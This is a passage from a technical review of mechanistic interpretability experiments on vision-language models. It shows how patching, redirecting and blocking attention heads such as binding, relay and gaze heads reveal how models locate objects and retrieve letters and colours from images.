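A plain swap has α = 1, but they set α to 2. The place part of the key then becomes 2p_B − p_A, which overshoots B by the whole distance between the two codes. A larger edit may be necessary to outweigh the true coordinates that the rotation still supplies. But keys like these may never occur naturally, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model works without an edit. The 2025 result doesn't have this problem, since it used a plain swap. For the other five models, a comparison with random vectors of the same size, like the one Feng and Steinhardt made for text, would show whether the direction of the edit matters as much as its size.

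The key swap affects whole layers. Assouel and colleagues made a more specific edit, changing only the queries of the feature retrieval heads, though they used photorealistic images of two animals. The edit steered the colour in more than 79 per cent of cases in every model.

### Paired runs with coded outcomes

Gandikota and colleagues edited queries, keys and values one head at a time in Qwen3-VL-8B, using their letter task with four panels in each image. The model computes its answer at the colon that ends the prompt. Every answer is a letter and the shape only identifies the panel, so the experiments test how the model retrieves a letter drawn inside a shape, not how it retrieves a colour or shape word.

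Each experiment uses two runs, a source and a target, and copies something from the source into the target. The two images contain the same four shapes in different orders and have no letters in common, and the two questions ask about different shapes. In this invented pair, the target run asks about the star and the source run about the heart:

| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Correct answer |
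|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Star, M | Heart, F | Circle, W | Square, H | M |
| Source | Circle, A | Square, S | Heart, U | Star, N | U |

The letter that the target run gives after the patch reveals what the patch carried:

| What the patch carried | Answer in the target run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | M | The model still reads its own star. |
| The request for a heart | F | The target's heart is in panel 2. |
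| The layout of the source image | H | The source's star is in panel 4. |
| The location that the source run had worked out | W | The source's heart is in panel 3. |
| The source's finished answer | U | The model repeats the source's letter. |
| The contents of the panel that the target is reading | A | The source has an A in panel 1. |

A patch that merely disturbed the model would produce no consistent letter.

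Gandikota and colleagues define each edit so that it changes only one thing. For a query patch, they replace one head's query at one token. Key patches need more care, because in this model four heads share each set of keys. The researchers therefore recompute the attention scores of one head with the source's image keys and leave the other three heads alone. For a value patch, they keep the head's attention weights and change its mixed value r to

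r′ = r + Σⱼ aⱼ (v′ⱼ − vⱼ)

where v′ⱼ is the source's value at token j and the sum runs over the tokens they have chosen, such as all the image tokens. Whatever the head took from other tokens stays the same. If the answer changes, the cause must be what the head copied from the image, which an output patch can't establish.

### Binding heads find the panel

The model begins to solve the task at the word "star", several tokens before the colon. When Gandikota and colleagues patched the outputs of 16 heads there, in layers 15 to 21, the target run gave the letter in the source's panel (W in the example) in 85.9 per cent of cases. Patching 16 random heads from the same layers did this in at most 0.1 per cent. The researchers call the original 16 "binding heads". Their outputs contain a pointer, a code for the location of the panel that matches the request.

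Separate patches at the same word reveal how the model arrives at the pointer:

| Patch at the shape word | What it carried | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | The request (F) | 81.0% |
| Image keys of 8 heads | The layout (H) | 83.1% |
| Queries and image keys of both sets, 10 heads in all | The location (W) | 95.0% |

Eight of these ten heads are also among the 16 binding heads. Their queries specify the shape to find, and the image keys indicate which panel contains it. The values add the panel's location, so replacing them with values from another image almost never changed the answer.

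In 8.1 per cent of cases, the query patch carried the location instead of the request. This is plausible because the pointer forms at this word while the binding heads are running, so heads in later layers may already have it in their queries. When the researchers ranked heads by how much their queries moved the request minus how much they moved the location, the patch carried the request in 94.5 per cent of cases and the location in none, although it now took 128 heads.

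Binding heads therefore do nearly the reverse of what the feature-retrieval hypothesis describes. They find a panel by its contents and return its position. Assouel and colleagues attribute this function to their ID retrieval heads.

The same heads also handle colours in the question. Gandikota and colleagues filled each panel with a circle of a different colour and asked for the letter inside one of them, such as the red one. They reused the heads they had already found. Patching the queries transferred the request in 98.9 per cent of cases, and patching the keys transferred the layout in 99.8 per cent. The image keys must contain the circles' colours for the model to match "red" to a panel like this. When a request combined two attributes, such as "the red star", patching the queries at the colour word alone changed only the colour part of the request in 78.6 per cent of cases. In all of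 these tests, the model uses colour to find the panel, and the answer is still a letter.

### Relay heads carry the location

The pointer has to move from "star" to the colon. To find the heads that move it, Gandikota and colleagues patched the values that each head at the colon takes from the preceding text tokens. Patching 16 heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, moved the answer to the source's panel in 87.5 per cent of cases. They call these relay heads.

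The source's text tokens contain more than the pointer, so something else might have moved the answer. To rule this out, the researchers patched only the source's binding-head outputs at "star" into a target run. They then copied the relay heads' values from this patched run into an unpatched target run. The answer moved in 89.0 per cent of cases, about as often as with the source's own values. When they instead kept the binding-head patch but restored the relay heads' original values, the model gave its original answer in 99.8 per cent of cases. The pointer that the binding heads write therefore affects the answer through the relay heads.

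Most of the effect of patching values comes directly from the shape word. Patching only the values at that word changed the answer in 47.3 per cent of cases, compared with 9.9 per cent for the question mark after it and at most 0.2 per cent for any other token.

Patching the whole residual stream at the colon gives results that match this timing. In layers 23 to 29 the patch mainly carried the location, most often at layer 24, where it did so in 78.6 per cent of cases. From layer 30 it carried the finished letter, so the model must turn the location into a letter between these two stages.

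### Gaze heads read the panel

The queries of the heads that do this should contain the location. Gandikota and colleagues searched for these heads by patching one head's query at a time at the colon, and selected 32 in layers 19 to 34, called the patch-selected gaze heads. Patching the queries of all 32 moved the answer to the source's panel in 74.0 per cent of cases, compared with 0.0 per cent for random heads.

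Patching more heads does not eliminate the remaining 26 per cent of failures. On the validation pairs, patching 8 heads moved the answer in 68.5 per cent of cases, and patching anywhere from 16 to 256 heads moved it in 73.5 to 76.5 per cent. Some information about the target's own letter may survive the patch because text tokens between the shape word and the colon have also retrieved it from the image.

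The researchers also tested whether the pointer's effect depends on these queries. Patching the binding heads at "star" normally sends the model to the source's panel. When they did this while holding the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the model kept its own answer in 98.4 per cent of cases. When they held the queries of 32 random heads instead, the pointer still took effect in 86.5 per cent of cases.

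Key and value patches then separate addressing from content for the letter task:

| What the 32 gaze heads take from the source image | Result in the target run | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Own letter (M) | 93.2% |
| Values | Source's letter in the same panel (A) | 93.7% |
| Keys and values | Source's letter in the same panel (A) | 87.9% |

The key patch is a good test of the addressing claim. In the example, the source keys come from an image with the star in panel 4. If a gaze head located the star by its shape, it would attend to that panel and return H. Instead, the heads nearly always attend to panel 1, even though the keys there now come from a circle. The two images' keys at panel 1 share only their position, so position is evidently enough to direct the heads there.

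The value patch is the most direct evidence in either study that attention heads retrieve an answer from image tokens. The patch keeps the target's attention weights and everything the heads take from text, but the model outputs a letter that appears nowhere in the target image. For letters, this supports both the content claim and the use claim.

An experiment with lists complicates the account of addressing. The requested shape appeared in several panels, and the model listed the letters of all of them. At the comma before the next letter, Gandikota and colleagues patched the gaze heads' queries to direct them to a particular panel. The model named that panel next in 88.2 per cent of cases when it held the requested shape and had not yet been listed, but in only 22.4 per cent when it held a different shape. The second figure rose to 85.1 per cent when the researchers also replaced the gaze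 heads' keys for that panel with those from the source image, where the panel did hold the requested shape.

In lists, the match between queries and keys depends on shape as well as place. This may be because the comma token compares the question with the image again, as Gandikota and colleagues found in other tests, so its queries could contain both kinds of information. The claim that place alone guides these heads still holds well for single answers.

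### From letters to colours

The gaze heads' success with letters doesn't guarantee that they retrieve other content. Gandikota and colleagues put a three-letter word inside each shape and asked the model for the word. Replacing the gaze heads' image values with the source's produced the source's word in 1.4 per cent of cases and its first letter in another 15.8 per cent. When the question asked only for a letter, the same patch on the same images produced the source's initial in 87.9 per cent of cases. The heads return about one letter's worth of information, so the model must get the rest of the word some other way.

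The two studies therefore cover different parts of the hypothesis. The key swap tests addressing directly and uses colour answers, but it acts on whole layers and gives only indirect evidence about values. The patching in Qwen3-VL-8B isolates the values of 32 known heads, but the answers are letters rather than colours. A direct test for colour would apply the value patch to the feature retrieval heads in the caption task. It would keep the attention weights fixed, replace only the values at the purple triangle's image patches with those of a pink triangle in the same place, and check whether the model writes "pink".

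### Heads chosen by patching and by attention

Of the 32 heads that patching identified, 23 are among the 100 that Gandikota and Bau had chosen by ranking heads on their attention in comic strips, and 29 are in the top 200 of that ranking. About three would be in the top 100 by chance. Selecting heads by attention alone had therefore found most of those that read the letter.

The 32 patch-selected heads nevertheless did better on both tests than the 100 attention-selected heads. Patching their queries moved the answer to the source's panel in 74.0 per cent of cases, compared with 64.2 per cent for the larger set. Replacing their image values brought back the source's letter in 93.7 per cent of cases, compared with 50.0 per cent for the larger set.

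This comparison changes two things at once, because the researchers had chosen one set by attention on comic strips and the other by patching on the letter task. Gandikota and colleagues therefore also calculated the gaze score on the letter task itself:

| Heads | Query patch: answer moves to the source's panel | Value patch: source's letter |
|---|---|---|
| 32 chosen by patching, letter task | 74.0% | 93.7% |
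| 100 chosen by attention, comic strips | 64.2% | 50.0% |
| 32 chosen by attention, letter task | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| 100 chosen by attention, letter task | 65.3% | 93.4% |

When both methods use the same task and 100 heads, the attention method matches the patching method on the value test. Much of the original gap of almost 44 points therefore came from the difference between comics and letters. Gandikota and colleagues attribute their smaller set of heads to their task, which only retrieves text, whereas describing a comic panel draws on colour, objects and mood. This difference could also explain why many heads chosen on comics do little for letters. The two gaze-score rankings share only 57 of their top 100 heads, consistent with Kadir and Sonntag's finding that such lists depend heavily on the task.

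Selecting heads by patching still works better when the sets are equally small. In the value test, the 32 heads selected this way bring back the source's letter far more often than the 32 with the highest gaze scores on the same task. They also do better on the query test, but that is less surprising because the researchers selected them for the effect of patching their queries. Using new pairs of images for the test rules out a fluke of the selection data, but the selection method still favours these heads. The value test is a fairer comparison because it wasn't used to choose either set.

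The gaze score is much worse at finding the other heads that the answer depends on. The top 100 heads by gaze score on comic strips include only 3 of the 18 heads made up of the binding heads and the two query and key heads outside that set, and 4 of the 16 relay heads. Random sets of these sizes would each have one or two heads in the top 100. The gaze score measures attention from the final prompt token to the image, whereas the binding heads act at an earlier word and the relay heads take the pointer from text.

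## Redirecting and blocking the heads' view of the object

Researchers can force an attention head to attend to a different part of the image, or stop it from attending to the image at all. Suppose the model has to name the colour of a red square next to a blue circle. If the model answers "blue" when researchers force a few heads to attend to the circle, then changing what those heads attend to is sufficient to change the answer, which would support the claim that the model uses them to find the colour. If the model can no longer answer "red" when researchers stop those heads from attending to the square, that would support the claim that their attention to the square is necessary.

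The main experiments of both kinds use comic strips and letters rather than colours.

### Forcing heads onto one panel

Gandikota and Bau redirected the 100 attention-selected gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, the heads whose attention best follows the panel in question. They did this through the attention mask, a set of numbers that the model adds to the attention scores before the softmax. For each image token j, the edited score was

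s′ⱼ = sⱼ + δ if j lies in the chosen panel

s′ⱼ = sⱼ − δ if j lies in any other panel

The scores of text tokens stayed the same. In the main experiments δ was 10,000, which is effectively infinite.

The test set was 500 computer-generated six-panel strips, with a different action and setting in each panel. Gandikota and Bau targeted each panel in turn, giving 3,000 cases, and always asked for the main action or event in the strip. Without the edit, the model summarised the whole story. For one strip, it wrote that a dog goes on a camping adventure. It described a person paddling a boat on a lake when the heads were forced onto the second panel, and a campfire when they were forced onto the sixth.

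Claude Sonnet then picked the panel that each answer matched best. Incoherent answers and answers almost identical to the unedited one counted as failures. Guessing would succeed 16.7 per cent of the time.

| Heads forced onto the chosen panel | Answers that matched it |
|---|---|
| Top 5 by gaze score | 36.0% |
| Top 10 | 45.3% |
| Top 50 | 63.2% |
| Top 100 | 83.1% |
| Top 200 | 73.0% |
| 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 | 14.6% |
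| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Redirecting five heads, less than half a per cent of the total, is enough to reach twice the chance rate. Redirecting every head breaks the text completely. Gandikota and Bau think the decline beyond 100 heads has the same cause, since a larger set includes more heads that the model needs to write fluently.

They seem to have chosen 100 heads using the same strips they report results on, so 83.1 per cent may be slightly too high. But 75 heads gave 76.3 per cent and 125 gave 79.4 per cent, so the exact number matters little. The wording of the question matters more, with accuracy ranging from about 60 to 80 per cent for other phrasings.

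The same edit was tested on image heads, which other researchers select by how much a head attends to the image, and on localization heads, which they select by how narrowly it does so. With 100 heads, the edit reached 69.0 per cent for image heads and 60.2 per cent for localization heads. With ten, it reached 10.0 and 24.3 per cent, compared with 45.3 per cent for heads selected by the gaze score. How well a head follows the question therefore predicts its influence much better than the other two criteria when the set is small.

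### Switching the target during a description

Gandikota and Bau also moved the heads' attention while the model was writing. They had it describe a strip in 300 tokens and switched the target panel every 50. The order was random, except that no panel kept its usual place, so a plain left-to-right description would score badly.

The rank correlation between the schedule and the order in which the model described the panels was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. With random heads, it was slightly below zero. After each switch, the model finished describing one panel and moved to the next within a few tokens. It still numbered its descriptions 1, 2, 3, even when they described panels 2, 4 and 3. The numbering must therefore depend on something other than where these heads attend.

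A second evaluation gave a weaker result. The language model judging the text was given the strip and all six segments, but not the schedule. It matched 71.1 per cent of segments to the scheduled panel, and the rank correlation fell to 0.59. These figures are more reliable because the judge did not know which panel was expected. With random heads, the same judge matched 16.4 per cent of segments to the schedule and found that the segments followed the panels in almost perfect left-to-right order.

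### When forced attention creates a new route

A head with all its weight forced onto one panel may be in a state that it never reaches by itself. Suppose that a head normally gives 5 per cent of its weight to the panel an experimenter chooses, 35 per cent to the other panels and 60 per cent to text. The edit multiplies the chosen panel's share by exp(δ), divides the other panels' share by the same amount, and leaves the softmax to rescale the total to one:

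| Edit | Chosen panel | Other panels | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| δ = 1 | 16% | 15% | 69% |
| δ = 10 | 99.9% | almost 0 | less than 0.1% |

The starting weights are invented, but the effect is general. A large δ takes away nearly all the text tokens' attention weight, even though the edit doesn't change their scores. The head stops reading text and writes the panel's contents into the residual stream, possibly at a strength that later layers never normally receive.

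Gandikota and Bau tried several values of δ. At δ = 10 the edit worked in 79.8 per cent of cases, close to the main result, so a bias of 10,000 is not essential. But as the table shows, even 10 is an extreme setting. At δ = 1 the answer matched the chosen panel in 33.2 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for random heads. This effect is smaller, but it is better evidence about the unedited model because δ = 1 leaves a head's attention much closer to normal.

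One of their controls shows more directly that forcing heads to attend to a panel can give them an influence they normally lack. In this control, they drew the 100 random heads from the half of the model's heads with the lowest gaze scores, instead of from layers 20 to 35. Redirecting these heads moved the answer to the chosen panel in 38.6 per cent of cases, more than twice the chance rate and slightly more than the top five gaze heads achieved. Heads with such low scores give little attention to the panel in question, so they can hardly be the usual source of the description, but once forced onto a panel, they could evidently pass on enough about it to change the answer.

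The edit was active both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. Information from the chosen panel could therefore also have reached the question's words, where later heads could read it. This indirect route can't explain the switching experiment, in which the edit acted only on newly written tokens.

Redirecting a head also changes both the content and the location it can return. If the description changes when a head is redirected to panel 4, the head may be returning the panel's contents, or only its location, which later heads then use to retrieve the contents. The value patches in the letter task avoid this ambiguity because they leave the attention weights unchanged.

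At least part of the effect probably works through a route the model normally uses. In the letter task, patching the same 100 heads with queries the model produces naturally also moved most answers to another panel, even though the heads still had access to text. For colours, the nearest equivalent is Assouel and colleagues' key swap.

### Text-reading heads pointed at other things

Heads that researchers find through one task may also read other kinds of content. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (September 2026), Feucht, Krojer and colleagues looked for the heads that VLMs use to read printed words. They placed random English words on photographs, asked the model to transcribe them, and decoded each head's output into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. They scored each head by the average probability it gave the printed word. Most of the high-scoring heads were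 in late layers.

Two of the highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-VL-2B attended to different parts of a cartoon frame depending on what Feucht and colleagues asked the model. The heads attended to a subtitle when the task was to transcribe the text, to a mouse when the question was about the animal, and to the lifesaver when the question was "What color is the lifesaver in this image?" The model answered "White". This is one of the few direct observations of where individual heads attend during a colour question, but it comes from a single image, and an attention map can't show whether these heads supplied the word "white".

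The researchers then forced the top 10 per cent of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, about 115, to attend to chosen image regions. They still prompted the model for the word in the image. The model wrote "bike" when the heads were directed at the printed word "bike", "feathers" when they were directed at a bird's wing, and "branch" when they were directed at a branch. At least in these examples, heads that normally copy printed words can also turn unlabelled parts of a picture into words. "White" or "wing" would have been just as reasonable for the wing, and the example doesn't show whether the same heads would return a colour if the model were prompted for one.

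Feucht and colleagues also built a faster version of the experiment from the heads' weights. They added up the output and value matrices of the chosen heads:

L = Σ W_O W_V

Multiplying a patch's vector by L gives roughly the combined output of all these heads if each put its full attention on that patch. Decoding the result produced sensible words, such as "cloud" for a patch of cloud, from the first layer of the language backbone onwards.

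However, the patches where an object's name was decoded matched the object's outline only loosely. The researchers marked every patch where the name was probable enough and compared the marked area with the object's real area, on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap. In Qwen3-VL-8B the average was 0.190, compared with 0.167 for random heads and 0.161 for decoding the patches without L. The researchers suggest that the model may store some information about the whole image in arbitrary patches. If so, a word decoded from a patch may not describe that part of the image.

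In one of their edits, they used L to find directions for "ant" and "iPod", then replaced the first with the second in the image tokens of a photograph. Qwen3-VL-2B then described an iPod on a green plant stem, with a glossy, reddish-brown finish. The description kept the ant's colour even though the object's name had changed, so the patch vectors must hold colour at least partly apart from the direction that encodes the name. This fits the content claim, but it doesn't identify the heads that read the colour.

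Feucht and colleagues tested whether models need the text-reading heads by replacing the heads' outputs with an average over 1,000 examples. Replacing the top 10 per cent destroyed the models' ability to transcribe words, while replacing the same number of random late heads did less damage. This is evidence that the models need these heads for printed words, but it doesn't extend to other attributes. Replacing the outputs also removes everything the heads write, including what they took from text tokens, so the test can't isolate the effect of losing their view of the image.

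### Cutting heads off from the image

Attention blocking does isolate that loss. Gandikota and colleagues set a head's scores for the image tokens to the lowest possible number before the softmax, so the image gets no weight and the head's remaining weights grow to sum to one. They used the letter task in Qwen3-VL-8B, with 500 pairs of runs in which the unedited model always answered correctly.

Seven tokens stand between the shape word and the colon where the model answers. They are the question mark, the formatting tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's, and the word "Answer". Their access to the image turned out to matter as much as that of the 32 patch-selected gaze heads:

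| What cannot attend to the image | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The 32 gaze heads at the colon | 88.2% |
| Every head at the colon | 98.5% |
| Every head at the seven tokens before the colon | 96.4% |
| The 32 gaze heads at the colon and every head at the seven tokens | 2.6% |
| Everything except the shape word | 5.3% |
| Everything except the shape word and the 32 gaze heads at the colon | 95.1% |
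| Everything except the shape word and 32 random heads at the colon | 4.8% |

Either the gaze heads or the seven tokens can supply the letter without the other, so neither is necessary.

The last three rows are the clearest evidence that the gaze heads' view of the image is sufficient. When only the shape word can attend to the image, the model can find the right panel but almost never names the letter. Restoring image access to 32 gaze heads, out of 1,152 heads in total, at a single token recovers nearly every answer, while restoring it to 32 random heads has no effect. Unlike the redirection in comics, this test doesn't control where in the image the heads attend.

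In the first two rows, the model loses almost 12 per cent of its answers when the 32 gaze heads are blocked, but only 1.5 per cent when every head at the same token is blocked. The letter must therefore still be available when the gaze heads are blocked. Perhaps the other heads at the colon, which can still attend to the image, sometimes bring in a letter from another panel, which competes with the copy held in the text tokens. Blocking every head would remove this competition. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it would also fit the finding that blocking the top 200 heads by gaze score, which include 29 of the 32, lost only 1.1 per cent of answers.

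Blocking all 100 attention-selected gaze heads at the colon also had little effect, losing 1.4 per cent of answers. Kadir and Sonntag likewise found that blocking such heads had no clear effect on questions about photographs. Gandikota and colleagues also searched directly for necessary heads by blocking one head at a time, ranking the heads by how much the correct letter's lead fell, and then blocking the highest-ranked together. Even with 256 heads blocked, the model lost at most 2.5 per cent of its answers, so no small group of heads at the colon is necessary for reading the letter.

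The gaze heads are also not always sufficient. When each shape contained a three-letter word and only the shape word and the gaze heads could attend to the image, the model wrote the right word in 16.1 per cent of cases and got only the first letter right in another 79.9 per cent. The 95.1 per cent result therefore applies to single-letter answers, and retrieving a colour might require a different set of heads.

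### Cutting off the location

The model depends more heavily on the relay heads, which carry the panel's location to the colon. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped these 16 heads from attending to text at the colon, 7.8 per cent of answers stayed correct, compared with 99.8 per cent when they did the same to 16 random heads. They did not directly alter the attention-selected gaze heads, but these attended most to the correct panel in 19.1 per cent of cases, down from 97.4 per cent.

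This block harms performance more than blocking the gaze heads' view, even though the relay heads don't need to read the image. Without the location, the gaze heads cannot select the right panel. The copy of the letter in the seven text tokens should have served as a backup, but the relay heads may also bring that copy to the colon, in which case blocking them cuts off both routes.

Redundancy also appears earlier in the process, when the model finds the panel. Blocking the 16 binding heads and two closely related heads from attending to the image at the shape word left 84.9 per cent of answers correct, while blocking every head there left 40.4 per cent. Many heads besides the binding heads must therefore help.

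The location can also reach the colon by two routes, directly from the shape word or through the seven tokens. The answer stayed the same in 99.7 per cent of cases when only the colon was blocked from attending to the shape word, and in 90.6 per cent when only the seven tokens were blocked. When both were blocked, it stayed the same in 25.3 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among four panels.

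These experiments block a head's attention to the image and its attention to text separately. Doing the same in a colour task would help to tell whether a wrong answer came from losing the colour or the object's location.

### Hiding one region instead of the whole image

The claim of necessity is about the target object, but the blocking experiments described so far hid the entire image. Gandikota and colleagues came closer to testing the claim with a task in which four of six panels contained the requested shape and the model had to list all four panels' letters. After the model gave the first letter, they hid the next matching panel from every token after the image, starting at a chosen layer.

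| Layers in which the next panel was hidden | Lists that skipped to the following matching panel |
|---|---|
| All layers | 84.8% |
| Layer 20 onwards | 72.2% |
| Layer 21 onwards | 37.4% |
| Layer 25 onwards | 2.8% |

Hiding a panel that did not contain the requested shape changed at most 0.2 per cent of lists. The loss therefore comes from hiding the particular panel the model needs, rather than from blocking part of the image in general. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the model chooses the next panel in layers 20 to 25. Before that choice, it can switch to another panel that also fits the question, unless the question has only one correct answer.

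The first matching panel was harder to hide. When the researchers hid it in every layer before the model wrote anything, the model started from the second matching panel in only 43.6 per cent of cases. In a related experiment, the model still gave the letter from a hidden panel in 30.9 per cent of cases. The researchers' explanation is that tokens of later panels can attend to tokens of earlier ones, so they may hold a copy of the hidden letter.

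The same leak could affect experiments with colours. Image tokens enter the backbone row by row, so in a two-by-two grid, tokens from almost every other object come after those of the upper-left object and can copy its colour. The lower-right object has far fewer tokens after it. Blocking only an object's own patches would then make the model seem to rely on them less than it does, especially for objects near the top of the image. An experimenter could check this by comparing results across object positions, or by also stopping later image tokens from attending to the object.

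### Direct and indirect routes from image to answer

According to Gandikota and colleagues, earlier studies traced image information to the answer along two different routes. *Cross-Modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes a route through the question tokens, and *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2025) describes a direct route from the image tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) finds that the route depends on the task.

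The letter task shows that both routes can exist in one model for the same question. A researcher who blocked only the colon would find almost every answer intact and might conclude that the letter travels through the text. Blocking only the seven tokens before the colon would give much the same result, which might suggest instead that the colon reads the image directly. Each experiment shows that the remaining route is sufficient, but not that the model normally leaves the blocked route unused.

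The value patch helps show which route has more influence when both are available. It left the seven text tokens unchanged, so they could still hold the original letter, but the model nearly always wrote the letter that the gaze heads had taken from the other image. The direct route therefore usually determines the answer when the two routes carry different letters, even though the model can get the letter without it.

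Blocking the feature retrieval heads at the final "a" of the caption would probably hurt performance more than blocking them at the end of a colour question, because an indirect route has less opportunity to form in the caption task.

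## When the model names the wrong attribute or object

Most of the experiments so far started from correct answers and tried to change them. Wrong answers provide another test, because each step in the feature-retrieval hypothesis can fail separately and should leave different traces. Suppose an image shows a red square and a blue circle, and the model gets the square's colour wrong. There are at least three possible causes:

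| What went wrong | Where the feature retrieval heads attend | What their output encodes | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads attended to the wrong object | The blue circle | Blue | "Blue" |
| The heads read the right patches badly | The red square | An unclear or wrong colour | A similar colour, such as "orange" |
| Later layers ignored what the heads read | The red square | Red | A colour that the text or the model's training suggests |

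When a model answers a question about a square incorrectly, an attention map can show that the heads attended to a circle instead. If the heads attended to the square, the map can't show whether they copied the wrong information or later layers failed to use what they copied, so researchers also need to decode what the heads copied.

### When objects share colours and shapes

Assouel and colleagues tested whether errors come from poor position codes by comparing two kinds of image in the caption task. In the first, objects share features, so a two-by-two grid might contain a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, all the combinations of two colours and two shapes. In the second, no colour or shape appears twice. They also made three-by-three grids in the same way, with nine objects drawn from three colours and three shapes, or from nine of each.

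An attention head should find it harder to locate the object a caption describes when other objects in the image share its features. Suppose an image contains four objects, and a head looking for the red square gives each one point for the right colour and one for the right shape. A softmax then turns the points into attention weights. If the other three objects are neither red nor square, the red square scores 2, the others score 0, and the red square gets 71 per cent of the weight. If one of the others is a red circle and another is a blue square, those two score 1 each, and the red square's weight falls to 53 per cent. Almost half of what the head retrieves then comes from the wrong objects. The scoring is invented, but any head that matches colour and shape separately would have this problem.

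Representational similarity analysis, which measures how closely the vectors at a token follow an object's position, gave results that fit this explanation. When objects shared features, accuracy fell, and the vectors followed position less closely both at the prompt tokens where the model records the places of objects it has already described and at the final prompt token, where it selects the target's place.

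However, this analysis compares different kinds of image rather than right and wrong answers on the same kind, so the weaker position codes and the errors could have separate causes. For example, suppressing colours already in the caption is a shortcut that fails when objects share colours, so accuracy could drop even if the position codes were perfect.

To test for a causal link, Assouel and colleagues took the outputs of the ID selection heads, which supply the target's position, from successful runs with distinct features. They averaged these outputs for each grid position, then used the averages to replace the same heads' outputs in images with shared features. The last column below divides the gain by the original gap between the two kinds of image:

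| Model | Accuracy, distinct features | Accuracy, shared features | Shared features, with replaced position codes | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Some of the errors must involve position, because a model that relied only on suppressing colours would gain nothing from a better position code. Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B gained least because its position codes were less precise to begin with, which would fit its lower accuracy on distinct features.

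But at least half of the gap remained in every model. The averaged codes may be imprecise, or the feature retrieval heads may not use them reliably when the objects look alike. Losing the colour shortcut could also explain some of the gap.

The replacement also gives the model the target's correct location, which could help regardless of why the model failed to find it. A useful control would take the averages from successful runs with shared features instead. If those averages helped just as much, the benefit would come from having any correct location rather than the clearer codes that distinct features produce.

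### Giving the model the right location

Assouel and colleagues also corrected errors on spatial questions, such as what colour the object directly above the square is. They first estimated the position IDs in the caption task, by averaging the outputs of the ID selection heads over runs in which the target had a given position. Then, in the spatial task, they added the average for the correct object's position to the output of each of the 100 highest-scoring ID selection heads:

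o′ = o + 2dᵢ

Here o is a head's original output, dᵢ is that head's average output for position i, and the factor of 2 strengthens the edit. Accuracy improved significantly in Qwen2-VL, the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The other two models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, already performed about as well as the task allows, so there was little to correct.

The averages came from a different task, so the two tasks must use similar codes for position. The edit supplies a location, and any particular colours should largely cancel out in the average, so the model must still get the correct colour from the image. In the cases that the edit corrected, the model could evidently read the colour but had too weak a signal about where to look.

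It is less clear why the model lacked that signal. It might have processed "above" incorrectly, failed to find the square, or found the right location but represented it too weakly. The edit would help in all three cases, because the experimenter has already identified the correct object.

### Colours that the model encodes but does not report

In most of the errors that Veikherman and colleagues studied on photographs, the image tokens contained the right attribute, but the model named a wrong one. They call these utilisation failures. The other errors are representation failures, in which the image tokens lack the evidence needed for the correct answer. Representation failures make up an estimated 15.6 per cent of errors for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 30.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

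The questions came from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a public collection of photographs averaging more than 17 objects each. Veikherman and colleagues removed cases in which two objects of the same type had different attributes. A typical question was about the colour of a traffic light and listed 11 possible colours in random order. Questions about material had 15 options and questions about shape had five. LLaVA answered 39.2 per cent of the questions incorrectly.

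Their main method ranks attribute words at the object's image tokens, but they compared it with a method that uses only attention. For each option, such as "yellow", they measured how strongly the word in the question attended to the object. Let A_in be the share of the word's image attention that falls inside the object's outline or box, A_out the share outside, and N_in and N_out the numbers of image tokens in the two regions. The attention densities are

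D_in = A_in / N_in

D_out = A_out / N_out

and the score for the option is

p = D_in / (D_in + D_out)

If 10 per cent of the image attention from "yellow" goes to an object that covers 20 of 500 tokens, D_in is 0.005 and D_out is about 0.0019, so p is 0.73. If the attention were spread evenly over the image, p would be 0.5. Veikherman and colleagues took the highest score among the heads in each layer and trained a logistic regression on the scores from all layers to predict whether the object was yellow.

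For the object itself, they measured attention from its name in the question. A second regression had to tell the densities inside the object's region from those outside. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each task, where guessing scores 0.5:

| What the regression predicts from attention | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Material | 0.78 | 0.77 |
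| Shape | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Which region contains the object | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Attention from the object's name located the object almost perfectly, but attention from the attribute words detected the attribute much less well. The method based on word rankings detected attributes better than attention did but located the object less well, scoring 0.90 and 0.81. This fits the distinction between location and content. But these scores combine the heads in each layer and measure attention from words in the question, so they don't measure what the feature retrieval heads do at the final prompt token.

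Veikherman and colleagues checked their method by adding noise to the object. As the noise increased to 90 per cent, the share of LLaVA's original errors in which they detected both the object and its attribute fell to 10.4 per cent, and the model's error rate rose to 74.7 per cent. The method therefore responds to what is visible, not just to which attributes are common for that type of object.

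A utilisation failure can have several causes. The heads may have attended to another object, their value matrices may not have copied the colour, or later layers may not have used it. The colour would be present in the object's tokens in all three cases, so the estimated share of utilisation failures doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Some of the errors may also come from the labels. Veikherman and colleagues merged similar descriptions to keep the lists of options short, counting off-white as grey and grouping octagonal and diamond-shaped objects with triangular ones. A model that reasonably calls an off-white wall white would therefore be marked wrong. Their regressions are trained on the same labels, so they could detect the "correct" grey and make a disagreement over names look like a utilisation failure.

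### Increasing attention to the object

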